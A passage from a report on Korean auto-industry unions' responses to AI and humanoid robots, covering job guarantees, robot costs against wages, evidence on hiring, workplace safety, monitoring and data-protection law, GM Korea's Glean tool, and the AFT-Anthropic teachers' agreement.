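Neither branch is on record as asking for a promise not to transfer workers, although Hyundai's phrase about working conditions might cover some transfers. The omission is surprising because a company that can neither dismiss workers nor let its workforce shrink will have to transfer them more often.

None of the four promises protects earnings. Hyundai's production workers receive hourly pay plus allowances for overtime, night shifts and special duty, so they can keep their jobs and still lose income when robots take over some of their hours. The branch therefore asked for a fixed monthly salary regardless of hours worked. On 8 July the two sides agreed to commission a study of this proposal and planned a joint task force to work out the details, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026).

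### Atlas

Hyundai Motor Group presented Atlas, a humanoid robot built by its robotics affiliate, Boston Dynamics, in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026, the day before the CES consumer electronics fair opened. The group planned to start using Atlas in 2028 at its electric and hybrid car plant near Savannah, Georgia, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). The robot would begin with parts sequencing, assemble components by 2030, and later take on jobs with heavy loads and repetitive motions.

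Parts sequencing means taking parts from racks and arranging them in the order the assembly line needs them. Cars on one line differ in colour, trim and equipment, so each seat or mirror has to arrive in time for the car it fits. A person doing this walks, lifts and reaches all day, which makes it an obvious first job for a robot with legs and hands. The demonstration in Las Vegas showed this kind of work.

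The group's plans grew over the following months. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) gave 2030 as the target for using Atlas in other countries. In May, The Korea Times reported that the group planned to deploy 25,000 of the robots and that Kia's chief executive had outlined plans to use them at American factories from 2029.

In its CES announcement, Boston Dynamics described Atlas as a robot that would work alongside people and take on hazardous and repetitive tasks. The group's vice chairman, Jang Jaehoon, told reporters in Las Vegas that robots would do undesirable work and create new kinds of jobs. Robots can do both and still reduce the number of people on a line. Repetitive tasks also make up much of the work in a car plant, so the description excludes little of it.

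The Hyundai branch answered on 22 January. In a statement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union* (2026), it declared Atlas unwelcome under any circumstances, but also set a condition for acceptance: "Without labor-management agreement, not a single robot can enter the workplace." By August, according to 설, the branch was asking for compulsory prior consultation, a weaker demand than agreement. Investors had reacted very differently to the robot, and Hyundai had become the third most valuable company on the Korean stock market. The branch commented that it did not know whether to laugh or cry.

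Accounts of the threat to Korean jobs differ. Lee wrote that the group planned to use Atlas on major production lines "here and abroad". In July, Financial News reported that the group had made no decision about humanoid robots at its Korean plants. Both can be true if the group hopes to use the robots in Korea eventually but has no schedule for doing so. Either way, the first robots will work alongside American workers in Georgia.

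The risk to Korean workers before then is indirect. If robots make the Georgia plant cheaper to run, the group has more reason to build cars there. *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책* (장, 2025), a policy paper by a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, argues that physical AI may well make overseas plants more attractive and is no remedy for the loss of factory jobs. It cites a 2018 OECD study which found that robots had somewhat slowed the movement of production out of rich countries but had not brought jobs back.

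A no-dismissal promise offers little protection against that kind of loss. Hyundai could assign new models to Georgia and let the workforce in Ulsan, its main Korean base, shrink through retirement. A promise to maintain headcount or replace retirees would keep the number of workers from falling, but the company would then be paying people it had less and less work for. This is probably why Kia's branch asked about where production would be located as well as about jobs.

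### A robot's cost beside a worker's pay

Published estimates put the price of one Atlas at about $130,000 (200 million won). The Asia Business Daily attributed the figure to the financial sector. Live in the Future's *$5.07 an Hour*, a blog post on the Hyundai strike, attributed it to a Korean government research institute, citing the Wall Street Journal. Hyundai has not confirmed the figure, so every calculation below uses an outside estimate.

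In its January statement, the Hyundai branch compared the robot with three workers who each earn 100 million won a year. The workers cost the company 300 million won annually, while a robot costs only its maintenance after the initial purchase. If one robot did the work of three people, the saved wages would cover its price in eight months.

The blog spread the purchase price of Atlas over five years and arrived at a cost of 5.07 dollars an hour, against 32.50 dollars for a production worker in Ulsan. The purchase price alone comes to 26,000 dollars a year, so to reach 5.07 dollars an hour the robot would have to work about 5,100 hours a year, or 14 hours every day. Any spending on upkeep would raise the hours needed. If the robot worked 2,000 hours a year, roughly as much as one person, the purchase price alone would come to 13 dollars an hour.

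Both comparisons also assume that the robot is as fast and reliable as a person. A fairer estimate has to vary that assumption. The table below uses the price of 200 million won, a working life of five years and, for illustration, yearly upkeep and power at a tenth of the price. On these figures the robot costs 60 million won a year, excluding interest, installation and the engineers who keep it running.

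| Work one robot does in a year | Robot's yearly cost | Pay for the same work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of three workers | 60 million won | 300 million won | Saves 240 million won |
| That of one worker | 60 million won | 100 million won | Saves 40 million won |
| That of half a worker | 60 million won | 50 million won | Loses 10 million won |

On these assumptions, Atlas pays for itself once it does 60 per cent of one worker's job. That is a low threshold for a machine that can work at night, but nobody has yet shown that Atlas can meet it on a real production line month after month. Notebookcheck's *Replacing workers with Atlas humanoid robots may not be feasible* disagreed with the blog, arguing that Atlas would be too expensive to replace people. It noted that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects the rival Optimus robot to cost 20,000 to 30,000 dollars, but only once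 Tesla builds it at scale. If Atlas fell to a similar price, it would no longer be too expensive to replace people.

Park Sang-man told The Korea Times that he expected mass production to make a robot running 24 hours a day far cheaper than an employee. The calculation supports that expectation for plants with night shifts and reliable robots. The support is weaker for sequencing, the work Atlas was designed to do first, because subcontractors do much of it around Hyundai's plants. If their workers earn less than 100 million won a year, the company saves less by replacing them.

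### Evidence from offices and hiring

Most of the Korean evidence on AI and jobs comes from offices and surveys of whole companies. It has little to do with humanoid robots but is directly relevant to software such as GM Korea's Glean.

AI had replaced some tasks at about 71 per cent of Korean firms, according to *S. Korea*, a news report of 6 April (Cho, 2026). At those firms, it had replaced around 10 per cent of tasks. If all the firms were the same size and the other 29 per cent had replaced nothing, AI would have taken over about 7 per cent of all tasks. The 71 per cent figure is only a rough indication, because the English version of the report gives neither the number of firms nor how the researchers chose them. A firm that loses a tenth of its tasks to AI also does not necessarily need a tenth fewer people, because they may spend the time on other work. Experts at the forum Cho covered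 said that the number of jobs had not yet fallen sharply.

The Korea Enterprises Federation published a better documented survey on 6 December 2026. It covered 395 firms with at least 100 employees, and 99.5 per cent of them used AI in their work. Among these users, 43.7 per cent (about 172 firms) expected AI to reduce the hiring of young people and beginners, and 38.2 per cent (about 150) expected AI to increase it, according to iNews24's *AI에 밀려 좁아지는 취업문…청년 채용 '빙하기' 오나* (2026). The gap of 5.5 percentage points could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the gap is about nine points in a random sample of this size.

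Expectations differed more clearly by firm size. Of the large firms, 49.5 per cent expected less hiring, while the most common answer among small and medium-sized firms, at 45.7 per cent, was more hiring. 세계일보's headline, *AI 활용 기업 44% “청년·신입 채용 줄일 것”…대기업은 절반* (2026), presented the expected decline as an intention to cut, but the federation reported a forecast. Firms can be wrong about their future hiring, and they may find it convenient to cite AI as the reason for decisions they would have made anyway.

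The firms expected demand for staff to fall most in office administration (67.2 per cent of them) and in sales, marketing and customer service (60.3 per cent), neither of which is production-line work. The survey gives the metal workers' union stronger grounds for concern about its office members than for opposing Atlas.

A government survey of software staff suggests the opposite pattern by firm size. It covers firms with at least ten employees that use software but do not sell it. 최 (2026), in *100인 미만 기업, AI에 일자리 직격탄...AI 도입률 5배 ↑·신입 채용 비중 ↓*, compared the survey's results for 2023 to 2025. In firms with fewer than 100 employees, AI adoption rose from 1.8 to 9.1 per cent, while the share of beginners in planned software hires fell from 44.4 to 24.2 per cent. In firms with 1,000 or more employees, 67.3 per cent of which had adopted AI, that share rose from 71.7 to 75.6 per cent.

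Even in the small firms, planned hires of beginners tripled, from 1,072 to 3,397. Their share fell only because planned hires of experienced staff grew faster, from 1,339 to 10,626. These figures cover only hiring plans for one occupation.

Korea lost 285,000 jobs held by young people between June 2022 and June 2026, with 94 per cent of the loss in industries highly exposed to AI, according to Bank of Korea figures in Prism Agenda's *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* (2026). In these industries, AI could do much of the work, whether or not employers use it. People in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries.

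Part of that shift reflects an ageing population, since fewer young people means fewer young workers. But the share of young people in work has fallen too. iNews24 reported that 42.9 per cent of those aged 15 to 29 were in work in October 2026, the thirtieth month in a row that the share was lower than a year earlier. Ageing cannot easily explain that fall, but a slow economy or employers' preference for experienced staff could. Judging the 94 per cent figure would also require knowing what share of young workers had jobs in the exposed industries to begin with.

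American research separates exposed and unexposed jobs more carefully. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track employment by age and occupation up to July 2025. According to 장, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 per cent among people aged 22 to 25, while it rose by more than 9 per cent among those aged 35 to 49. The losses were in occupations where AI tends to automate the work, and employment grew in those where it tends to assist the worker.

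Prism Agenda reports that by August 2026 the Stanford researchers put employment of 22-to-25-year-olds 19 per cent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The same article cites the strongest counter-evidence, a May 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that job advertisements in exposed occupations had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AI cannot have started that decline, although it may have deepened it later.

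If the Stanford pattern holds in Korea, the people most at risk are those whom companies have not yet hired, and a no-dismissal promise would not protect them.

### Evidence from factories

There is much less evidence on factory work. The clearest Korean case is an electronics company that makes multilayer ceramic capacitors, tiny components that store electric charge. Its workers used to inspect the capacitors by eye. After the company introduced a deep-learning system that recognises faults in images, the inspection staff fell from between 20 and 30 people to two or three, according to a 2024 study by 노세리 and colleagues that 장 summarises.

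That is a cut of roughly nine in ten for one task. The remaining workers manage the system and analyse its data, which is closer to an engineer's job than an inspector's. 장 does not say whether the company dismissed the others or gave them different work, which is what an employment guarantee would decide. A no-transfer promise can also be hard to keep in a case like this, because almost no inspection work was left.

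The same study covers a steelmaker that uses AI to schedule supplies of molten iron and automate the pouring of steel. The reported gains were shorter waiting times and steadier quality, and the study mentions no job cuts. Together, the two cases suggest that the effect on jobs depends on which task a system takes over, which gives the union a good reason to ask for an assessment before each installation. Two cases are too few to show how common either result is.

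By late 2025, 장 had found no study of Korean data confirming that AI had caused job losses. Workers at firms with AI also did not appear more likely to leave their jobs. 장 suggests that new jobs may be making up for lost ones, or that the replacement of workers may not have begun. The second explanation is the better one for humanoid robots, since Hyundai will not start using Atlas in production before 2028.

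Korea has a high density of ordinary industrial robots, about one for every ten manufacturing workers. This ratio is weak evidence about jobs because it rises both when companies install robots and when they employ fewer people.

장 also cites 2021 OECD research that found no net fall in national employment after new technologies spread, although jobs at high risk of automation grew much more slowly than others. Job growth elsewhere in the economy helps a car worker only if another employer nearby pays similar wages for the same skills.

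Estimates of how many Korean jobs AI could automate depend heavily on the method. 장 and colleagues scored the tasks within each occupation and found that 9.8 per cent of employed people had jobs open to automation by generative AI. A different measure, based on whether AI replaces or complements the worker, put the share at about 25 per cent of jobs, many of them in offices and sales. Production workers have low scores on the basic measure of exposure because it covers only what software can do. A robot that can pick up parts would change the result, so these estimates don't show that assembly-line jobs are safe.

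Figures for AI use vary even more. In a government survey of about 15,000 companies with at least 50 employees, 6 per cent had adopted AI in 2023, including 3.8 per cent of manufacturers. The employers' federation's figure of 99.5 per cent is from three years later and counts any use of AI at work. Part of the difference is real growth, but the federation's figure would also count a company where a few office staff use a chatbot, which is very different from using robots on the production line.

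### Present workers and later ones

*KCTU's Digital Policy Push Risks Protecting Yesterday's Jobs* (2026), by the think tank ITIF, makes the most developed case against this kind of protection. It criticizes the digital policy of the metal workers' confederation, not the Kia or Hyundai demands, but the argument applies to them. ITIF sees no evidence of large-scale job loss from AI. Total employment in January 2026 was about 28 million, about 108,000 higher than a year earlier, and the OECD has found little overall effect of AI on employment in its member countries.

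ITIF adds that unions speak for a minority with secure jobs. About 35 per cent of workers in firms with 300 or more employees belong to a union, compared with 1.3 per cent in workplaces with 30 to 99 workers and 0.1 per cent in those with fewer than 30. Rules that protect existing jobs would therefore help people who are already well placed. The young, the self-employed and workers in small firms would lose out, because companies would adopt productive technology more slowly.

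The employment total is weak evidence on this question. An increase of 108,000 is about 0.4 per cent, and it can easily hide losses in one age group or industry. In August 2026 total employment was 184,000 higher than a year before, but the youth employment rate had fallen by one percentage point, as Prism Agenda reports. Figures from January 2026 also could not show the effect of robots that Hyundai first presented that month. ITIF is right that mass unemployment has not arrived, but the Hyundai and Kia branches were asking for protection against future job losses, which has to be agreed before those losses happen.

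ITIF concedes part of the union's case when it writes that workers in highly unionised sectors are more likely to face automation in large manufacturing firms. If so, the metal workers have more reason than most workers to want a guarantee, even if their jobs have been secure until now.

The complaint about later workers is stronger, but its strength depends on which promise the company makes. In the plant with 1,000 workers, a no-dismissal promise protects all current workers but lets the company go without hiring anyone new for as long as it chooses. Under a replacement promise, 40 new people get a job there every year. The Hyundai branch's demand to fill vacancies from natural attrition with regular staff would therefore help the young workers whom ITIF says unions neglect. Its demand for a later retirement age would hurt them, because each older worker who stays on delays a vacancy.

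A replacement promise also has a drawback for later workers. 장 cites official projections that Korea's working-age population will fall by about a quarter, from 36.57 million in 2023 to 27.17 million in 2044. If large carmakers had to keep their staffing levels constant, they would take a growing share of a shrinking workforce, and hospitals or small suppliers would find it harder to recruit. The same decline makes a no-dismissal promise easy to keep, because so many workers will leave of their own accord. The two sides could avoid fixing today's staffing levels for decades by reviewing a replacement promise every few years.

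ITIF would rather the government spent money on retraining, job matching and temporary income support. It reports that only 13 per cent of Korean adults take part in learning, against an OECD average of 40 per cent, and that 42 per cent of firms that have adopted AI train their staff to use it. But these figures also support the union's case. Retraining and a no-dismissal promise are more compatible than ITIF allows, because a company that cannot dismiss its inspectors has a strong reason to retrain them, whereas one that can replace them may leave the expense to the state.

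Employers' groups object to rigidity more than to job security. At a seminar on 7 July, Kim Chang-beom, vice chairman of the Federation of Korean Industries, warned that companies tied to the rigid labour market of the industrial era could hardly lead in the age of AI, according to 전자신문's *한경협 “AI 시대에 맞는 새로운 고용 패러다임 모색해야”* (2026). His organisation was looking for a model that combined productivity with stable employment. A no-dismissal promise that left companies free to move people between jobs might come close to that, but a headcount promise at each plant would not.

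A strict guarantee could harm later workers most by discouraging investment in Korea. Hyundai Motor Group plans to invest 26 billion dollars in the United States by 2028 and 125 trillion won, about 81 billion dollars, in Korea over five years, according to Financial News. Business leaders warned that higher labour costs could disrupt those plans, though they were speaking mainly of the bonus demands. If a guarantee made new Korean plants too expensive to staff, the group could build its next plant in Georgia instead while still keeping its promises to current workers.

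## Safety at work, monitoring and personal data

Workers who keep their jobs under an employment guarantee may work beside robots that took over other people's tasks. The union's remaining demands concern the risk of injury from these robots and the data that the robots and the company's software record about the people around them. The union has drafted clauses on data and monitoring, but the outline that Park Sang-man gave The Korea Times has no separate clause on safety. Safety comes up only in the joint assessment of working conditions and in Park's view of where robots should be used first.

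### Robots without a fence

Most industrial robots in a car plant are arms bolted to the floor inside a fence. Opening the gate cuts the power and stops the arm. The fence protects passers-by, but not the people who have to go inside to clear a jam or test a part. In November 2023, at a sorting plant in Goseong, in the south of the country, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers crushed to death a technician who was checking its sensors.

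Robot carts can't be fenced off because they have to cross floors where people walk. A cart can hit someone at a blind corner, pin a person against a rack or drop its load. Manufacturers fit laser scanners that slow the cart when something comes close and stop it before contact. This works only if the cart can stop within the scanner's range, and its stopping distance depends on its speed, its load and the state of the floor.

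A humanoid is harder to stop safely than a robot arm. An arm that loses power locks its brakes and stays in place, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person in danger. Atlas weighs about 90 kilograms and could press on someone beneath it with up to 880 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits sustained force on the chest to 140 newtons, about a sixth of that. Humanoids also learn many of their movements from examples, and a software update can change how a whole fleet moves, so a safety test done at installation may be out of date a month later.

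The Korean labour ministry's safety rules already require a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a robot that could injure someone, or pressure mats or light beams where a fence is impossible. The ministry can waive the fence for robots that meet Korean or international standards. Such standards exist for robot arms and driverless trucks, but in 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting one for robots that have to balance to stay upright.

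The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds little on factory robots. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI in listed fields, which include nuclear facilities, medical devices and transport, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Manufacturing is not on the list, although the government can add fields by decree.

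Workers have a stronger legal position on safety than on any other part of the AI demands. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to involve workers in assessing risks, and allows a worker to stop work and leave when an accident is imminent. Larger workplaces must have a safety committee with equal numbers of worker and employer representatives. When an employer brings in dangerous machinery, the committee votes on the safety measures, and a deadlock goes to an arbitrator. Unions therefore share the decision on how to make a robot safe, but not on whether to buy it. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, executives can also go to prison for a year or more if they neglect their safety duties and a worker dies, including a subcontractor's employee.

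The union's joint assessment would differ from the committee's discussions mainly by starting earlier and covering more. By the time the committee discusses protective measures, the company has usually chosen the machine. A study before the purchase could compare a fast cart with a slower one and look at staffing and safety together. For example, if robots leave one person alone on a stretch of line at night, nobody else is there to press the stop button if that person gets trapped.

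In the Pressian column on companies that adopt AI, 오 proposes adding other effects of AI to the regular risk assessment, including the pace of work, the pressure of surveillance and the strain of correcting a system's mistakes. This would extend a procedure designed for machinery to office software. The extra cost would be small because employers already have to carry out the assessment, but the two sides would find it much harder to agree on a safe level of strain than on a safe stopping distance for a machine.

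### Dangerous work first

Park wanted robots to be used first for dangerous work, such as underwater tasks in shipyards, and not for tasks that employ many people. Underwater work meets both criteria because divers who clean or inspect hulls can drown or get caught in machinery, and a shipyard needs few of them.

In welding, the wish for safer work conflicts with the wish to keep jobs. Welders risk burns, electric shock and eye damage, and they breathe fumes that the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified as carcinogenic in 2017. On ships, they often work inside cramped steel compartments. Welding is also one of the main trades in a shipyard, so using robots for this dangerous work would also eliminate jobs.

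Suppose a shipyard replaces twelve welders on one section of a hull with twelve robots that weld at the same speed, and one operator can look after three robots. The yard then needs four operators, so eight people no longer breathe the fumes but lose their jobs. Many of them would probably be subcontractors' employees, who are the majority of workers at the big shipyards. A promise by the shipbuilder not to dismiss its own staff would not help them.

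Automation may not reduce the hazard for the welders who stay. Robots work best on long, straight seams in open halls, where good ventilation can make welding fairly safe for people too. Cramped corners are harder to automate, so a yard could give half of its welding to robots and leave the remaining welders with work that is, on average, more dangerous than before. Park's principle would prevent this if the two sides applied it to each kind of seam instead of the whole trade. The yard would then have to pay for machines that can work inside a double hull before it could profit from automating the easy seams.

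Employers could also interpret "dangerous" so broadly that the principle excluded no task, since lifting parts all day injures backs and shoulders too. A usable clause would need a measure of danger, such as the plant's accident and sickness records, and terms for the workers who leave the task. The natural offer to welders is training as robot operators at the same pay, but the example has only four such posts. Without an offer, some of the other eight would understandably prefer to keep the hazardous job.

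### Data, algorithms and human judgement

The draft clauses on personnel decisions cover software that helps decide whom to hire, promote, transfer or dismiss. Korea has no separate law on employees' data, so the general rules apply at work, according to Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). These rules are mainly in the Personal Information Protection Act. The table compares the union's clauses with that law and the AI Basic Act.

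| Union's clause | Personal Information Protection Act | AI Basic Act | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose data and algorithms | Publish the criteria for automated decisions; explain a decision on request | Operators of high-impact AI must plan how to explain its results | Disclosure to the union in advance, including for tools that only advise a manager |
| No full replacement of human judgement | A person can refuse some fully automated decisions | Operators must ensure human supervision | A rule that covers everyone without an objection, and a standard for the review |
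| No secret monitoring without consent | Consent is one of several legal grounds | No specific rule | Consent even where the employer has another legal ground |

The closest existing right is in Article 37-2 of the data-protection law, which legislators added in 2023. It applies when a "completely automated system" (as translated in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*) makes a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or duties. The person can object, and the organisation must then drop the decision or take a step such as having a human reconsider it, unless it has a compelling reason to refuse. The person can also ask for an explanation. Chambers gives the example of a job applicant rejected by an AI interview.

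Two limits make the right much less useful to employees. It covers only final decisions made without substantive human involvement, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment-law firms. If a program ranks 200 workers for promotion and a manager approves the list in an hour, or 18 seconds per person, the company can still argue that a human made the decision.

The right to object also does not apply when the decision is based on the person's consent, a statute or a contract with the person, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the *Personal Information Protection Act*. An employer might obtain consent through a form that new staff sign, or argue that appraisals are part of carrying out the employment contract. Staff could then still ask for an explanation but not refuse the result.

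The union's clause on human judgement would close the second gap, since no one would have to object and no consent form would remove the protection. It would do little about the first, because a company that gives a manager 18 seconds per worker has not "fully" replaced human judgement. A better clause would name the reviewer, specify what information the reviewer must read, and give that person authority to change the result. It could also require a yearly count of how many results reviewers changed. If managers never changed a ranking, the union would have good evidence that the review was a formality.

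The demand for consent could leave workers with less legal protection. Consent removes the right to object to an automated decision, so a worker who signs a broad form on "AI processing" could give up that right while believing the form protects them. An agreement should keep consent for different uses separate, such as consent to a camera and consent to an automated appraisal.

Employers can object to disclosure on the grounds that the algorithm belongs to the supplier and that staff who know the criteria will tailor their work to the score. But the union only needs to know what data goes in and how much each item counts, not the source code. If attendance makes up 40 per cent of a score, the union can check whether people on sick leave or parental leave score lower. The data-protection law lets people authorise a representative to request explanations for them. A union official who requested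 explanations for several hundred members might find patterns that no single explanation would reveal.

The AI Basic Act goes further on paper. It classes AI used for judgements on employment as high-impact. Article 34 then requires plans for managing risks and explaining results, measures to protect users, and human supervision, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). But results need to be explained only as far as is technically feasible, and operators need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on human rights, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*.

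These duties fall on "AI business operators", companies that develop AI or provide products and services that use it. In *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, Rhim advises multinational employers that they may count as operators, particularly if they develop AI or use tools that materially affect people's rights. He finds no broad duty to tell staff about AI at work. A carmaker that merely subscribes to personnel software could argue that only the supplier is an operator.

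South Korea's AI Framework Act was a compromise that favoured industry. The legal scholar Sangchul Park reports in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) that the science ministry called its approach "minimum necessary regulation". Civic groups wanted a law modelled on the European Union's, with bans on certain uses of AI, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission asked for a human rights impact assessment. Park opposed copying the European Union. A binding joint assessment in a metal workers' collective agreement would go beyond the "efforts" the act requires.

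Under the data-protection law, an employer can monitor workers without their consent if it has a legitimate interest that is "manifestly superior" to their rights and the monitoring stays within a reasonable scope. The employer must collect as little data as possible and, in a dispute, prove that it did. A separate law on labour-management councils makes equipment for monitoring workers a subject for consultation, but the employer makes the final decision.

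The union's clause would therefore strengthen the worker's position, but its wording in Park's outline is loose. It would stop companies from using AI to "secretly monitor workers without their consent", so an employer could post a notice, say the monitoring was no longer secret, and continue without consent. Dropping "secretly" would fix this but make the argument over safety cameras harder.

### GM Korea and Glean

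Glean searches the files, e-mails and messages that an office keeps in programs such as Google Drive, Gmail and Slack. When an employee asks a question, a language model plans the search, Glean's search engine finds the documents, and the model writes an answer. 오 explains that Glean can switch between models from different suppliers. A company that disclosed its algorithm when it introduced Glean could be running a different one a few months later, so a disclosure clause would have to cover changes too.

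In June, the GM Korea branch warned that uses of AI such as evaluating workers could violate human rights, Kwon reported. Members approved a settlement on 28 July (김, 2026, *한국GM, 임단협 타결…기본급 9만2000원 인상·성과급 1500만원*), but it evidently did not end the argument. By November, the branch's office chapter was complaining that managers were already checking how much each person used Glean.

오 draws on the chapter's newsletter and adds two claims to its complaint. He argues that a company able to count one person's use can also see what that person does with the tool, and that the company's purpose must be appraisal. Neither claim is certain. Software can show a manager how much someone uses a tool without showing the questions they ask, and the manager may use those totals to decide who needs training or whether the subscription is worth its price. GM Korea said in June that staff used Glean only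 for tasks such as searching internal information, but its statement did not address individual tracking.

The newest legal protections would probably not help the office staff. If a manager gives someone a poor appraisal based on a usage chart, a human has made the decision, so Article 37-2 does not apply. A search assistant is also not high-impact AI unless the company uses it for judgements on employment. The older general rules are more promising. Staff could argue that GM Korea collected the records to run the software and needs separate consent to use them in appraisals. The company would also have to prove that it needs figures on individuals.

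How often employees use Glean is a poor measure of their performance. Someone who knows where the documents are asks fewer questions than a newcomer, and an employee worried about a low figure can raise it with pointless searches. If GM Korea used the figures in appraisals, it would soon have less reliable information about whether Glean was useful.

The worry about productivity that Kwon reported is a reasonable objection to requiring the union's agreement for every use of an office tool. It does not justify tracking individuals, because monthly totals for each department would show whether staff use Glean, provided each department is large enough that one person's figure can't be worked out. As a compromise, the branch could accept Glean for office work, and the company could promise not to use individual records in appraisals. 오 proposes a similar rule, under which companies would disclose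 how they collect usage figures, prompts and data on behaviour, and would not use them to appraise or discipline workers or to press them to produce more.

Companies also need workers' knowledge to make such tools work. On 19 November, GM and other large American companies that use AI called on policymakers to listen to them because they deal with it every day. 오 replied that employees are the ones who actually deal with it, catching its mistakes and rewriting its answers. This is a good argument for consulting office staff about Glean, but they are less likely to report its mistakes frankly if they think managers are reading their searches.

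Managers at GM have endorsed human control of AI in general terms. Brian McMurray, the president of GM's Korean research and development company, told a technology fair in Daegu in October that the real question about AI was whether people still had control (김, 2026, *맥머레이 GM 연구개발 사장 "AI 시대에도 결정권은 인간이 가져야"*). The office chapter's dispute is about which people have that control, since managers who track their staff with software also control the software.

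### Cameras that prevent accidents

A robot cart that stops for people needs sensors to detect them, and those sensors can also record them. Even without a camera, the cart's log includes when it reached each workstation and how long it waited there. If only one person works at a station on each shift, the log records that person's pace, even if it doesn't include a name. The union's demand for carts that never hit anyone therefore makes it harder to meet its demand that workers not be secretly monitored.

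The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* defines mobile cameras to include devices mounted on movable objects such as vehicles and drones, which would appear to cover a robot cart. But the special rules for cameras apply mainly to places open to the public. On a factory floor, the employer's legal basis for filming and the limits on what the footage may be used for matter more.

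Korean metal workers have already fought over workplace cameras in court. The truck maker Tata Daewoo installed cameras at its factory, citing security and fire prevention, and officials of the KMWU chapter there covered them with plastic bags. In June 2023 the Supreme Court overturned the officials' convictions for obstructing the company's business, finding that covering cameras that filmed people at work without their consent could be justified. A genuine safety purpose therefore does not make every camera lawful.

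Individual consent is a poor solution on a shared floor, however. If 49 workers agree to a cart's camera and one refuses, the company has to switch off the camera, move the worker or stop using the cart there. Switching off the camera would endanger the other 49. Workers may also not feel free to refuse an employer they depend on for a living. Agreement through the union would avoid both problems, but the majority would decide for the one who objected. It is also doubtful that a union's signature counts as that person's consent under data-protection law.

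Limiting what the system keeps is easier. To stop in time, a cart has to detect a person in its path, but it doesn't have to identify them. Distance sensors can often detect people without producing a recognisable image. If the cart needs a camera, it can process the pictures on board and delete them within seconds, saving a recording only when it makes an emergency stop. A company that wants to keep every image for a month needs a reason other than preventing collisions.

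Recordings from emergency stops are the most difficult part. After an injury, footage can show that a worker ignored a warning or that the cart was going too fast, so the employer or the union might want it, depending on what it shows. Footage of near misses could help prevent accidents, but only if workers do not expect a penalty for appearing in it. If the company disciplines the first person recorded taking a short cut, others will learn where the cameras cannot see them, and meeting a cart in those places is dangerous.

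The data-protection law restricts the use of personal information for a new purpose, which should stop an employer from using safety footage to appraise workers. But the employer can try to avoid the restriction by announcing two purposes from the start, such as "safety and work management". An agreement could prevent this by allowing the footage to be used only for safety.

### The American teachers' agreement with Anthropic

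Schools provide a detailed example of such drafting. On 9 November 2026, the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City affiliate announced what AFT (2026) called a legally binding agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the agreement covers Claude for Teachers and that school districts can ask for the same safeguards in their own contracts. 오 reported for Korean readers that Microsoft had accepted the same terms in September.

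The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars companies from training AI models on student or teacher data, even with names removed, apart from a narrow exception for safety. It also prohibits practices including keystroke logging, continuous attention monitoring, facial recognition, gaze tracking and emotion inference. AI may not make decisions for teachers or students without meaningful human review or prior approval.

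The Korean draft clauses have nothing comparable to this list. A ban that names gaze tracking leaves little to argue about, whereas a company and a union might disagree for months over whether gaze tracking counts as "monitoring". The standard also covers changes after signing. A supplier must give notice before activating a feature that collects new kinds of data or acts on its own, and the school can switch the feature off. A similar clause would address changes to the models behind Glean.

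A company must report a data breach within 72 hours. If it seriously violates the terms and does not correct the violation, the academy or the union can expel it from the standard and publicize the expulsion. They can also seek a court order in urgent cases. A school district has its own right to terminate its contract or claim damages only if it has asked for the protections and written them into that contract.

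This is not a collective agreement, because Anthropic does not employ the teachers, as 오 points out. It had no duty to bargain with their unions, and the agreement does not cover pay, hours or jobs. Anthropic signed with the National Academy for AI Instruction, the federation's initiative for teaching educators to use AI, rather than with a union. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Anthropic described itself as part of the academy. Modan (2026) reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that the commitments last two years unless both sides renew them, and that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, hopes to see the safeguards "embedded in law".

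The difference matters most for monitoring by an employer. The published standard lets a school district approve otherwise prohibited tracking practices in writing, and teachers' prompts belong to the district and its students. Teachers therefore gain protection against the software company but little against the district that employs them. The National Academy for AI Instruction also excludes general-purpose search and workplace-assistance products from its definition of educational products, so the definition would not cover Glean.

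Korean unions would therefore have to change the parties to the agreement as well as translate the text. The safety exception is the part most worth adapting to robots. A supplier may use protected data for safety only as far as necessary and may not reuse it for another purpose. It must delete the data when that purpose ends, keep records that an auditor can check, and bear the burden of proof. These conditions would allow a cart's camera to record an emergency stop but not a month of footage, and the carmaker would have to show who had watched the recording. The carmaker would have to make that promise directly to the union, and could not have the school district's power to approve exceptions for its own use.

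## What the law obliges employers to negotiate, and with whom

Korea's Trade Union and Labor Relations Adjustment Act determines whether a carmaker can refuse even to discuss such a promise. The Yellow Envelope Act amended two definitions in Article 2 of that law that matter for AI. A company can now count as the employer of people it never hired (paragraph 2), and a disagreement over a managerial decision can now count as a labour dispute (paragraph 5). The amendment also changed Article 3 to limit the damages companies can claim from unions and their members.

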